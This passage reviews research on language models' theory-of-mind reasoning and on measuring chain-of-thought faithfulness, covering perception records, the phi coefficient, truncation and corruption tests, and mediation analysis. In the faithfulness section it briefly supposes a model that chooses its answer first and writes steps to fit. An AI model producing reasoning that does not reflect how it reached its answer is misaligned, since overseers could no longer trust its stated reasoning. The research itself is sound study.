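Those tasks, however, test spatial viewpoint. In one, a die has a picture on each face, and the model has to work out what someone standing opposite sees. In the other, four objects sit at the corners of a table, and the model has to describe how they look from another side. A perception record for the radish story only requires knowing who was in the front yard. The models also had to reply with an option letter and no reasoning, which must make it harder to rotate a table of objects. The low scores therefore don't contradict Jung and colleagues' results.

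CogToM's See-Know task is closer to the radish story because it tests how characters' perceptions affect what they know and do. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues note that children usually master the See-Know task early. The result suggests that a strong model could still make mistakes about the connection between seeing and knowing when it has to answer immediately. It doesn't show how the same model would do after writing a record.

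### Giving the model a correct record

In Jung and colleagues' perception-to-belief test, the prompt contains the gold record, in the same JSON format that PercepToM uses, followed by the question. The full story appears only inside the record.

They compared this with a version of PercepToM that uses the gold record instead of the model's own to remove unseen events. The table shows both results for ToMi, along with the model's accuracy when it has only the plain story.

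| Model | False belief: no record | False belief: gold record, all events | False belief: unseen events removed | True belief: no record | True belief: gold record, all events | True belief: unseen events removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% | 73.9% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% | 89.4% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
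| Llama-3 70B | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% | 45.4% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% | 74.3% | 89.4% | 75.7% |

Llama-3 70B answered 68% of the false-belief questions wrongly when its input included a correct record. It did far better with no record. When code used the same record to remove the unseen events, the model's accuracy was 98%. A correct record in the input is therefore not enough for a correct answer, even for a model that can answer the questions once the unseen events are removed.

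The other four models also did much better with the events removed, but the gold record raised or lowered their scores less. Jung and colleagues left the remaining three models out of the event-hiding comparison because those models were weaker at naming perceivers. With the gold record, false-belief accuracy rose from 29.0% to 72.4% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 23.7% to 43.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fell from 12.7% to 10.4% for Gemini. The mean across all eight models rose only from 50.2% to 52.0%. Small differences from the no-record scores may mean little, because Jung and colleagues report the same no-record scores for their 600 sampled questions as for the benchmark they sampled from, so it is unclear which set of questions produced them.

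They conclude that the models hardly benefited from the record. That is fair for false beliefs, but on true beliefs mean accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and seven of the eight models improved. When each model's true- and false-belief scores are averaged, the record raised accuracy by about 7 to 11 points for seven models and lowered it by 6 points for Llama.

Llama seems to have changed which answer it favoured. Without a record, it did well on false beliefs and badly on true ones, as if it tended to name the object's old location. With the record, the pattern reversed, as if it tended to name the current location. Claude 3 Haiku's scores moved the other way, rising 43 points on false beliefs and falling 25 on true ones. Presenting the story as a record clearly affected both models' answers, but much of the effect seems to have been a general shift towards one location, whatever the record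 implied about the character.

On FANToM's false-belief conversations, the gold record did almost nothing by itself.

| Model | No record | Gold record, all utterances | Unheard utterances removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.7% | 2.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 0.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.6% | 2.0% | 16.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.9% |

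Some of the questions in these sets can be answered with little more than knowing who was present for a particular exchange, which the gold record states. Failing them suggests that the models had trouble extracting information from the record, apart from any difficulty with beliefs. The strict scoring makes it unclear how much trouble they had, because a model that got four question types right and one wrong would also score zero.

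### Is it a failure of inhibition?

Jung and colleagues attribute the gap between the two gold-record conditions to weak *inhibitory control*, a cognitive science term for the ability to suppress responses to irrelevant stimuli while pursuing a goal. Psychologists have linked this ability to the development of theory of mind in children. In the radish story, this would mean that the sentence about the bottle still influences the answer even though the record shows that Liam did not perceive the event.

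Jeon and Lee also write about inhibition, but they define it purely by behaviour. A model inhibits if it answers correctly even though the prompt contains events the character doesn't know about. They state that this makes no claim about the model's internal mechanisms. Inhibition in this sense can't explain why a model answers such a prompt correctly, since the term only means that it did. With two options, a model that guessed would count as inhibiting half the time.

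Jeon and Lee use the definition to argue that event hiding is not a form of inhibition. In the Stroop test, participants see a colour word such as "blue" printed in red ink and must name the ink colour with the word in front of them. Jeon and Lee compare removing the sentence about the bottle to letting a participant rewrite "blue" as "red" before answering.

Jung and colleagues' explanation of why models fail depends on the two conditions differing only in whether the irrelevant events are included. They say the extraction step is the only difference. But in their printed prompts, that step changes several things at once, and any of these changes could be another explanation.

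One difference is the format, since the gold record is a JSON list while the filtered story is ordinary sentences introduced as the scenes that a character such as Lucas knows about. High true-belief scores show that models could read the sentences inside the JSON, but not that they used the names, because a model that ignored every name and reported the object's latest location would also do well on true beliefs. Giving the models the same gold record in plain English would help show whether the format matters.

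The list also covers every character. To find out what Liam believes about the radish, a model has to look for his name in each row and notice that it is missing from the last one, because the list never states that he missed the move. The filtered story requires no such search, and its introduction names the character whose knowledge it describes. Jung and colleagues count other characters' perceptions among the irrelevant information that models fail to suppress. But failing to combine entries from a list is a different problem from being unable to disregard an event.

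The models also could not reason step by step before answering, because the ToMi prompt asks for a one-sentence answer without explanation. On the plain story, a step-by-step instruction raised Claude 3 Sonnet's false-belief accuracy from 27.7% to 88.0%, far above the 38.4% it achieved with a gold record and an immediate answer. Jung and colleagues did not combine the gold record with step-by-step reasoning, so their result may not hold for a model that reasons from the record before answering.

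Finally, removing the unseen events may turn the question into reading comprehension, which is probably most of the explanation on ToMi's false-belief questions. But filtering does not make every question easy. On true-belief questions, four of the five models did worse with the filtered story than with the full gold record, and GPT-4o's score fell from 85.4% to 66.0%. Filtering removes few events from these stories, so GPT-4o usually still had the information it needed to answer.

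SymbolicToM turns the question into one about where the object is, and with it GPT-4o answered every true-belief question correctly. Jung and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better because the question was simpler. If so, asking where someone will look may itself have led GPT-4o to treat the person as mistaken.

### Stating what the character does not know

Jeon and Lee's preliminary study shows that a model can do better even when the story still includes the events a character didn't see. They used Percept-ToMi's gold annotations to find each event that the target character missed, and inserted the character's name and "does not know that" before it. The last sentence of the radish story would become "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish to the bottle."

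They report that false-belief accuracy rose substantially and that no model's true-belief accuracy fell. They take this to confirm that models can inhibit responses to events a character did not see once the character's ignorance is explicit.

The result is evidence against the idea that the model fails simply because the bottle sentence is present. Both the JSON record and the modified story contain that sentence and mark it as something Liam missed, but the marking seems to have worked much better in the modified story. There, the inserted words appear right beside the event, concern only Liam, and state that he is unaware of it.

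However, they also make some of the inferences for the model. A perception record states that Jackson and Owen perceived the move, and the model has to infer that Liam did not perceive it and so does not know about it. The modified story supplies that conclusion. Jeon and Lee's study therefore skips the step from not seeing to not knowing, which Jung and colleagues set out to test. The model only has to work out that someone who does not know about the move still believes what he believed before.

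A model might even answer correctly without considering beliefs. If "does not know that" appears before the object's move mainly in false-belief stories, the model could get the right answers by simply ignoring any sentence that begins this way. Its answers would then depend on the written information, but the model would in effect be doing its own event hiding. An experimenter could test how far this dependence goes by inserting the words where they are false.

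### When the record is the weak link

Replacing a model's own perception record with the gold record also shows how much its perception errors lower its accuracy. With event hiding on ToMi's false-belief questions, the gold record raised Llama-3 70B's accuracy from 74.4% to 98.0%. Llama's perception accuracy on these stories was 71.8%, the lowest of the five models compared. GPT-4o gained 8 points and Claude 3 Sonnet gained 5, while GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral changed by less than one point. On FANToM's false-belief conversations, no model gained more than about 3 points, so perception errors account for very little of the error that remained with event hiding.

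Wilf and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-3.5-Turbo and SimToM. They paid four annotators to write the filtered stories. The annotators received the same instructions as the model, plus a reminder to keep only text from the story, and they did not see the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then answered the questions using the human-written versions.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToMi, false belief | BigToM, false belief | ToMi, all | BigToM, all |
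|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM, model's own filtering | 81.0% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 81.62% |
| SimToM, filtering prompt with three examples | 85.5% | 90.5% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| SimToM, human filtering | 96.0% | 96.0% | 82.0% | 98.0% |

Human filtering removed most of the errors on false beliefs. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models of the time could nearly solve these benchmarks if they took perspectives as well as people do. With three worked examples of filtering (middle row), GPT-3.5-Turbo achieved most of the improvement that human filtering gave on BigToM, but less than a third of it on ToMi's false beliefs.

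On ToMi, the overall score of 82% hides a weakness on true beliefs. Two fifths of the questions are about false beliefs, two fifths about true beliefs, and one fifth about where the object is or was. SimToM answered all the questions in the last group correctly when the model did its own filtering. If it also did so with human filtering, the overall score implies only about 59% on true beliefs, not far above guessing. GPT-4o showed the same weakness with gold records and event hiding. But on BigToM the overall score implies 100% on true beliefs, so the problem is probably specific to ToMi's stories or questions.

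The two groups appear to disagree about what holds models back, largely because their tests differ. Wilf and colleagues blame perspective-taking, which here means producing the record, while Jung and colleagues find that models produce good records and then fail to use them. Wilf and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the lowest perception accuracy on ToMi of Jung and colleagues' eight models. Wilf and colleagues also measured the effect of better records only with the unseen events removed, which makes the later steps easier, and did not give GPT-3.5-Turbo a human-written perspective alongside the full story. Jung and colleagues ran the equivalent test with a gold record, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 43.2% of false-belief questions correctly.

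Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's records by reading its responses to 50 of ToMi's false-belief questions under both SimToM and PICTURE, and counted two kinds of mistake.

| Mistake in the record | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Treats an event the character missed as known | 18% | 2% |
| Treats an event the character perceived as unknown | 30% | 6% |

These percentages correspond to 9 questions against 1, and 15 against 3. The differences are probably too large to be chance, even in such a small sample. But the second comparison may penalize SimToM more. Its output is a shortened story, so any sentence the model fails to copy looks like one it judged unknown to the character. PICTURE's output is free text, where leaving out an event does not necessarily mean the model judged it unknown to the character. The count also does not separate errors about the object from harmless ones.

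In a separate analysis, Jeon and Lee took 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered wrongly with PICTURE, half about true beliefs and half about false ones. In 80% of the responses, the model misdescribed the character's perspective. For example, Emma watches Alexander move some peas to a bathtub and later leaves the lounge. The model wrote that she had left before the move, and accordingly answered that she expected him to search the crate where the peas had been.

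In the other 20%, the model left out a step that the answer required, often on second-order questions. In one story, Logan moves some broccoli from a drawer to a bucket after Lucas has left. The question is where Logan thinks Lucas will look for it. The model correctly wrote that Logan saw Lucas leave and that Logan knew the broccoli was in the bucket. It left out what Lucas knew and answered "bucket".

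## Whether correct steps go with correct answers

In the broccoli story, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote an incomplete record and gave a wrong answer. If a model's steps and answers are usually right or wrong together, that may be a sign that it uses the steps it writes. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) based a measure of faithfulness on this idea in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX.

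The scored steps are statements of belief, which come one link after perception records in the chain of reasoning. After each sentence of a story, the model writes what the main character now believes, then answers the question in the same response. For the radish story, the right sequence for Liam would be "unknown" three times and then "crate" three times. This sequence doesn't show who saw the move. A model might write the last "crate" because it worked out that Liam had left, or because it copied the previous entry.

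### False-belief stories with one detail changed

The stories in this test extend an earlier dispute about whether models understand false beliefs at all. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks that models could not have memorized, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) then changed small details of Kosinski's tasks. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still attributed a false belief to her.

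In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out why models fail on it. They concluded that models often fail to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model with this problem could write a correct perception record ("she sees the bag") and still get her belief wrong.

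Nickel and colleagues wrote seven scenarios by hand and made up to ten altered versions of each. The first five alterations in the table come from Ullman's paper, and the other five are new. Each story has 16 questions, for a total of 1,088, but most are controls, such as "What does the container really hold?" The table shows accuracy on the false-belief questions, averaged over the six models.

| Change to the story | Answer only | With belief steps | Difference |
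|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% | +22.4 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% | +4.6 |
| A preposition changes, so the object is on the container instead of in it | 32.9% | 24.2% | −8.8 |
| The character can't read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8.3 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% | +4.5 |
| The question is about someone else's belief | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 |
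| The object changes by itself, as when mangos ripen | 55.7% | 43.6% | −12.1 |
| The story has irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% | +11.9 |
| The character goes by past experience | 50.8% | 51.9% | +1.1 |
| A known liar tells the character what is inside | 36.1% | 61.1% | +25.0 |
| The character infers the contents from someone's tastes | 37.6% | 25.5% | −12.1 |

Writing the steps helped most on unaltered stories and on those with a liar. Nickel and colleagues suggest that writing them hurts when the answer depends on an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, because the later steps weaken that detail's influence on the answer. They recommend using chain of thought selectively.

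The evidence that it hurts is weak, though. Judging from the percentages, each model answered only 6 to 14 questions per type of story. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for single models include zero for every drop on these questions but exclude it for six of the gains. Llama 3, the most accurate of the six models, didn't lose accuracy on any of the eleven types.

Newer models seem to do better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models including GPT-5 and Grok-4. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case newer models had seen his in training. The reasoning models were consistently more robust. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes the models more reliable at finding the right solution but does not give them a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning. However,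 *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still describes the performance of frontier models as brittle under simple changes.

De Haan and colleagues' results can't show whether answers depend on the steps, because their scoring gives no points when the reasoning is wrong, even if the answer is right. Nickel and colleagues treat the correctness of the reasoning and the answer separately, but they left out reasoning models because nobody can generally control how those models structure their reasoning.

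### When a sequence of beliefs counts as correct

In one of the unaltered stories, Esther finds an opaque paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables". She doesn't open the bag, and then she reads the label. The story has five sentences, and her correct belief about the contents is "unknown" after each of the first four and "vegetables" after the fifth. Nickel and colleagues wrote a sequence of correct beliefs by hand for every story. Where the text allows more than one reading, they gave a set of acceptable beliefs, and a model's earlier entries limit which later ones are accepted.

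A model's sequence passes if it is a *proper subsequence* of an acceptable hand-written one, in the following sense. An algorithm compares the two sequences from left to right and moves forward in both when the entries match. When they don't, it skips the hand-written entry if that entry repeats the one before it; otherwise, the model's sequence fails. The two sequences must also have the same last entry.

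Under this rule, "unknown, vegetables" is correct for Esther, since it leaves out only repetitions. "Sweets, vegetables" fails at its first entry, because Esther has no way of knowing about the sweets. But both sequences end with the right belief, so a model that copied the last entry into its answer would be correct either way. Nickel and colleagues illustrate the task with a similar case, in which a faulty sequence leads to the right answer.

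The test therefore requires every step to be correct, including steps that may not matter to the answer. Jung and colleagues' perception score instead gives partial credit for each correctly labelled sentence.

### The phi coefficient

Once each sequence and each answer counts as simply right or wrong, every response falls into one of four groups. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

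| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Steps wrong | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient with each variable coded as 1 or 0. Writing n₁₁ for the number of responses with both right, n₀₀ for both wrong, n₁₀ for only the steps right and n₀₁ for only the answer right,

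φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁. n₀. n.₁ n.₀),

where the four terms under the root are the row and column totals. Here φ = (50 × 25 − 5 × 20) / √(55 × 45 × 70 × 30) = 1150 / 2280, or about 0.50. A value of 0 means no association. A value of 1 would mean that steps and answers were always right together or wrong together.

Nickel and colleagues call a model faithful if φ is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. The invented model qualifies, even though 20 of its 45 wrong sequences (44%) come with right answers. If someone rejected every answer that came with wrong steps, almost half of the rejected answers would be correct.

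The six real models had coefficients from 0.306 (Yi) to 0.584 (Llama 3), all statistically significant. Llama 3, Llama 2, DBRX and Mixtral passed the threshold, while Vicuna and Yi did not. Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly faithful but also subject to other influences.

These coefficients are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. The published p-values imply about 130 questions per model, which matches the number of false-belief questions. With that many questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for Mixtral's 0.429 runs from about 0.28 to 0.56. Only the two Llama models' coefficients are clearly above 0.4. These intervals are probably too narrow, since the questions all come from seven scenarios and are not really independent.

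### From correlation to dependence

A high correlation shows that the quality of a model's steps is related to the quality of its answers. According to Nickel and colleagues, it also suggests that the steps causally contribute to the answer, but a model whose answers don't depend on its steps can produce the same coefficient.

Suppose a model works out its answer directly from the story and would give the same answer whatever perception steps it wrote. It is asked 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions, it gets the steps right 90% of the time and the answer right 90% of the time. On the hard ones, it gets the steps right 10% of the time and the answer right 30% of the time. Within each group, whether the steps are right is independent of whether the answer is right.

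| | Both right | Only steps right | Only answer right | Both wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 hard questions | 3 | 7 | 27 | 63 | 0 |
| All 200 | 84 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 0.49 |

Within each group, the answer is equally likely to be right whether the steps are right or wrong. Pooling the groups gives a correlation of φ = 0.49, because steps and answers both tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones.

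The real questions varied in difficulty by at least this much. With belief steps, DBRX answered all the unaltered false-belief questions correctly but only 7.1% of those where the character had to infer the contents from someone's tastes. Nickel and colleagues report one coefficient per model across all story types. Separate coefficients for each type would reduce this problem, but they would be very noisy with at most 14 questions per type.

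Apart from difficulty, a positive φ could also arise if a model chose its answer first and then wrote steps to fit it. Those steps would often be correct if the answer was correct, and wrong otherwise. Nickel and colleagues infer from their results that models generally don't do this, but a positive φ doesn't rule it out.

The scoring rule also produces some of the agreement. For a question about what Esther believes is in the bag, the correct last entry ("vegetables") is also the correct answer, so a sequence can pass only if the model has already written the right answer. When the model then repeats it, the two variables agree, even if the earlier entries had no influence. φ therefore partly measures whether a model gives the same answer twice in a row.

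Nickel and colleagues also calculated a measure without the last-entry requirement. It is the length of the longest acceptable match between the two sequences, divided by the length of the model's sequence. The table shows how this fraction correlates with correct answers.

| Model | φ, last entry must be right | Correlation without that requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.370 |
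| Llama 2 70B | 0.549 | 0.390 |
| DBRX | 0.489 | 0.214 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.429 | 0.242 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.342 | 0.482 |
| Yi 34B | 0.306 | 0.212 |

On this measure, only Vicuna reaches 0.4, and it was one of the two models that had failed before. Nickel and colleagues see the fraction as a cruder approximation of their strict test and take the lower correlations as a sign that the fraction is less useful. The lower correlations could also mean that much of φ came from the last entry.

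The comparison can't separate these explanations, because it both drops the requirement and replaces a pass-or-fail score with a fraction. The last entry also still counts towards the fraction when it matches. A cleaner check would apply the strict test to every entry except the last. If φ stayed high, that would at least show that correct earlier steps go with correct answers.

A low coefficient wouldn't show that answers are independent of the written steps either. For the invented model with φ = 0.50, suppose that all 20 wrong sequences with right answers contain one early mistake but end correctly, as "sweets, vegetables" does. Suppose also that the 25 wrong answers that follow wrong sequences each repeat a wrong last entry. Then the answer matches the last entry in 95 of the 100 responses. The model could be copying its last entry almost every time, and so depend very strongly on one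 written step, even though φ is only 0.50.

Nickel and colleagues' results on control questions hint that the written steps influence answers. They report that asking for belief steps lowered accuracy on many of these questions, including ones about the true state of the world. A record of what Esther believes doesn't help a model answer what is in the bag, and might make it more likely to answer "vegetables". Because the researchers chose which prompt to use, a difference in accuracy between prompts is evidence that the prompt had an effect, which a correlation between steps and answers can't show. But the effect was small. Over all 16 types of question, four of the six models lost between 0.3 and 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the other two gained. The longer output format might also have caused the losses.

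### Gains when the steps are wrong

If accuracy rises when a model writes steps, even on questions where those steps are wrong, the gain may come from the format or the extra text. Nickel and colleagues call this a *placebo effect*. To test for it, they split the questions by whether the model's steps were right and compared accuracy with and without the steps in each group. They report that most models, with the exception of Mixtral, gained substantially only where the steps were right.

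The figure for this result has inconsistent labels. The left panel is titled "Incorrect CoT" and shows an overall gain of 18.9 points, while the right panel is titled "Correct CoT" and shows a gain of 7.0 points. The caption first matches these titles but later places incorrect reasoning on the right. The titles are probably correct because, according to the caption, wrong reasoning could help Mixtral more than right reasoning, which fits the larger gain in the "Incorrect CoT" panel.

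Even with the labels sorted out, the figure's numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's tables. If the figure's two groups together contain all of Mixtral's questions, Mixtral's overall gain must lie between 7.0 and 18.9 points, but the tables give a gain of 6.8 points on all questions and 3.0 on false-belief questions. The figure may cover a different selection of questions, so its exact values deserve little weight.

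A more general problem is that questions are divided after the model has written its steps, according to whether those steps are right, so the two groups differ in difficulty from the start. The last-entry rule also makes right answers likely in the group with right steps. We would expect a gain there if the steps caused the answers, but the rule would produce some of it even if they didn't. And if a model already answers most of the easy questions correctly without steps, it has little room to improve on them, which could make right steps look less useful than they are.

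A gain with wrong steps needn't be a placebo effect, either. "Sweets, vegetables" counts as wrong, but its last entry could still lead a model to the right answer. To show that the content makes no difference, an experimenter would need steps with no useful information about Esther's belief.

### Asking another model to judge faithfulness

Scoring steps against hand-written sequences takes a lot of work and works only for stories where someone can write the sequence down. Shinoda and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o mini which of two responses was more faithful. One response opened with the sentence about putting ourselves in the character's shoes and the other with "Let's think step by step". They used only questions that the answering model got right with both openings.

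| Benchmark and answering model | Judge preferred "shoes" | Tie | Judge preferred "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, Mistral 7B | 17.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |
| ToMATO, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 67.5% | 14.3% |
| ToMATO, Llama 3 70B | 11.3% | 79.5% | 9.2% |
| ToMBench, Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 53.9% | 20.5% |
| ToMBench, Llama 3 8B | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| ToMBench, Llama 3 70B | 9.5% | 78.0% | 12.5% |

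Most comparisons were ties, and the differences in the rest were small. Shinoda and colleagues then looked separately at each category of question, such as first-order beliefs or emotions. The "shoes" opening generally raised accuracy more in the categories where the judge preferred it more often. They take this to suggest that the opening improves performance by making the reasoning more faithful.

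Some of their results fit this poorly. On ToMBench, the judge preferred Llama 3 70B's step-by-step responses, yet the "shoes" opening raised that model's first-order accuracy from 61.3% to 68.0%. This was the largest average first-order gain for any of the three models on either benchmark. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than faithfulness may contribute.

A bigger difficulty is that the judge was assessing correctness rather than faithfulness. Its instructions are to consider how truthful the responses are, solve the question itself first, compare both answers with its own, and correct any mistakes. They don't mention whether the reasoning produced the answer, so a judge that follows them will favour the response with fewer errors. It is then unsurprising that better reasoning and higher accuracy go together, and the same alternative explanations apply as for φ.

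The judge may not be very good at assessing correctness either. When GPT-4o mini answered first-order ToMBench questions itself, without a reasoning instruction, it got 60.2% right, a lower score than that of Llama 3 70B, whose reasoning it was judging. Shinoda and colleagues randomized the order of the responses and checked that the judge didn't simply favour longer ones, but these precautions don't help when the judge's own solution is wrong.

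A competent judge can still find a false statement about the story, a contradiction between two steps, or an answer that doesn't follow from the steps. But because Shinoda and colleagues used only correctly answered questions, their comparison left out responses in which correct steps came before a wrong answer.

When the steps are true and the answer follows from them, the judge cannot tell whether the model used the steps, because the response can read exactly the same either way.

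## Changing the written record to see whether the answer changes

When two responses read the same, one way to find out whether the answer depended on the written steps is to change only those steps and ask for the answer again. Researchers developed the basic tests on exam-style questions, and most of them can also be used on the radish story.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking the chain

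*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports four tests on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. The tests used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought collected per question, averaging four sentences each.

In one test, they cut each chain short after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If a model already gives its final answer, "crate", after the first line of its perception record, the later lines didn't change that answer.

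In another test, a second model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. For example, one problem states that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. After the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The equivalent for the radish story would be to write that Liam saw the move.

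| Task | Answer differed after a cut | Answer differed after a mistake | Accuracy gain from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 12% | 21% | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | +2.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

The percentages are averages over the places where the cut or mistake could fall. Writing a chain barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, but LogiQA's answers depended on the chain more than those of any other task except AQuA, so an accuracy gain is a poor guide to dependence. The percentages are higher for mistakes than for cuts in every row, but some of the difference may be chance, because the model generated the rest of the chain again after each mistake and could have reached a different answer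 anyway.

The remaining tests checked other explanations for the accuracy gain. A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of each chain, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the gain probably didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain, so the extra length alone didn't produce it either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later form of the dots test, which replaces the chain with a single "..." because repeated filler had proved less reliable, and checks whether the answer changes. For the radish record, a changed answer would show that something in the text mattered, but that could be the statement about what Liam saw or just the word "crate".

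Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. They suspect that a model relies less on its chain when it can already predict the answer. If so, we should expect perception records to have little effect on strong models' answers, since GPT-4o already answered 80% to 90% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly without writing one.

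### Effects through the reasoning and effects around it

*Mediation analysis* measures how much the written reasoning matters compared with the problem itself, which these tests don't show. It splits a cause's influence into the part that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. For the radish question, the story is the cause, the record is the mediator and the answer is the outcome.

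Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this to chains of thought. Let x₀ be a problem and r₀ the reasoning written for it, and let x₁ and r₁ be an altered problem and its reasoning. If a(x, r) is the model's accuracy when it sees problem x with reasoning r, then

indirect effect = a(x₀, r₀) − a(x₀, r₁)

direct effect = a(x₀, r₀) − a(x₁, r₀).

The indirect effect passes through the reasoning, because only the reasoning changes. The direct effect bypasses it.

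On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. For GPT-4, the figures were 21.0 and 30.0. GPT-4 often wrote correct steps in place of the swapped ones. But on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a larger indirect effect than ChatGPT (40.0 points against 15.3), so neither model consistently relied more on its reasoning.

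Swapping whole chains makes a small effect hard to interpret. One original question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version is about Neptune. Reasoning about Neptune doesn't fit the Vulcan question, so a model could reasonably disregard it. A perception record allows a much smaller swap, because two records can describe the same event and differ only in whether Liam saw it.

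### Two stories crossed with two records

Suppose an experimenter writes two versions of the radish story. Sentence 5 is "Liam leaves the front yard" in one version and "Liam stays in the front yard" in the other. Owen then moves the radish to the bottle in both. There are also two records, "Liam did not see Owen move the radish to the bottle" and "Liam saw Owen move the radish to the bottle". Both records mention the bottle, and neither states what Liam believes or where he will look.

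A one-sentence record works better here than a full table of events. The table has a row in which Liam leaves, so changing only the row about the move would make the record inconsistent.

Pairing each story with each record gives four combinations. The record fits the story in two of them and conflicts with it in the other two. The experimenter inserts the record as the start of the model's response and has the model answer immediately after it. If an interface doesn't allow this, the record has to go in the prompt, where the model may treat it as a claim by the user. The table gives invented rates for how often a model answers "bottle".

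| Rate of "bottle" (invented) | Record: did not see | Record: saw | Difference between records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story: Liam left | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Story: Liam stayed | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Difference between stories | 0.65 | 0.62 | |

The record effect is the average of the differences between records, (0.30 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.285. The story effect is the average of the differences between stories, (0.65 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.635. The story therefore affects this model's answers more than twice as much as the record does. The two effects add up to 0.92, which is the difference between the two combinations where story and record agree (0.97 − 0.05). About 31% of that difference comes through the record.

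The model's accuracy on ordinary stories would not show any of this, because a quite different model could have exactly the same accuracy. When the model writes a correct record, it answers correctly 95% of the time if Liam left and 97% if he stayed.

| Invented model | Left, not seen | Left, seen | Stayed, not seen | Stayed, seen | Record effect | Story effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.285 | 0.635 |
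| Uses only the record | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Uses only the story | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.92 |

Experimenters should report all four rates as well as the averages. Suppose a model's rate is 0.05 when Liam left, whatever the record says. When Liam stayed, the rate falls from 0.97 to 0.40 if the record says he didn't see the move. The record effect is also 0.285, but this model follows the record only when it says Liam didn't see the move, which might be a general bias towards treating characters as mistaken.

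The story effect includes every way the story can influence the answer without going through the written record. For example, the model could work out again, without writing it down, that Liam left before the move. The answer could therefore be based on what Liam perceived even when the story effect is large.

### When the answering call sees only the record

If a two-call prompt passes only the record to the second call, the second call is identical for "Liam left, record: saw" and "Liam stayed, record: saw". The true rates for the two must therefore be equal, so the story effect is zero by construction.

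The story effect is zero for every model, including one that ignores the record and picks a container at random. That model would answer "bottle" half the time in all four combinations, while a model that used the record perfectly would answer "bottle" only when the record listed Liam as having seen the move. Only the record effect distinguishes the two. Any measured difference between the two stories is sampling noise, so it can be used to check how noisy the experiment is.

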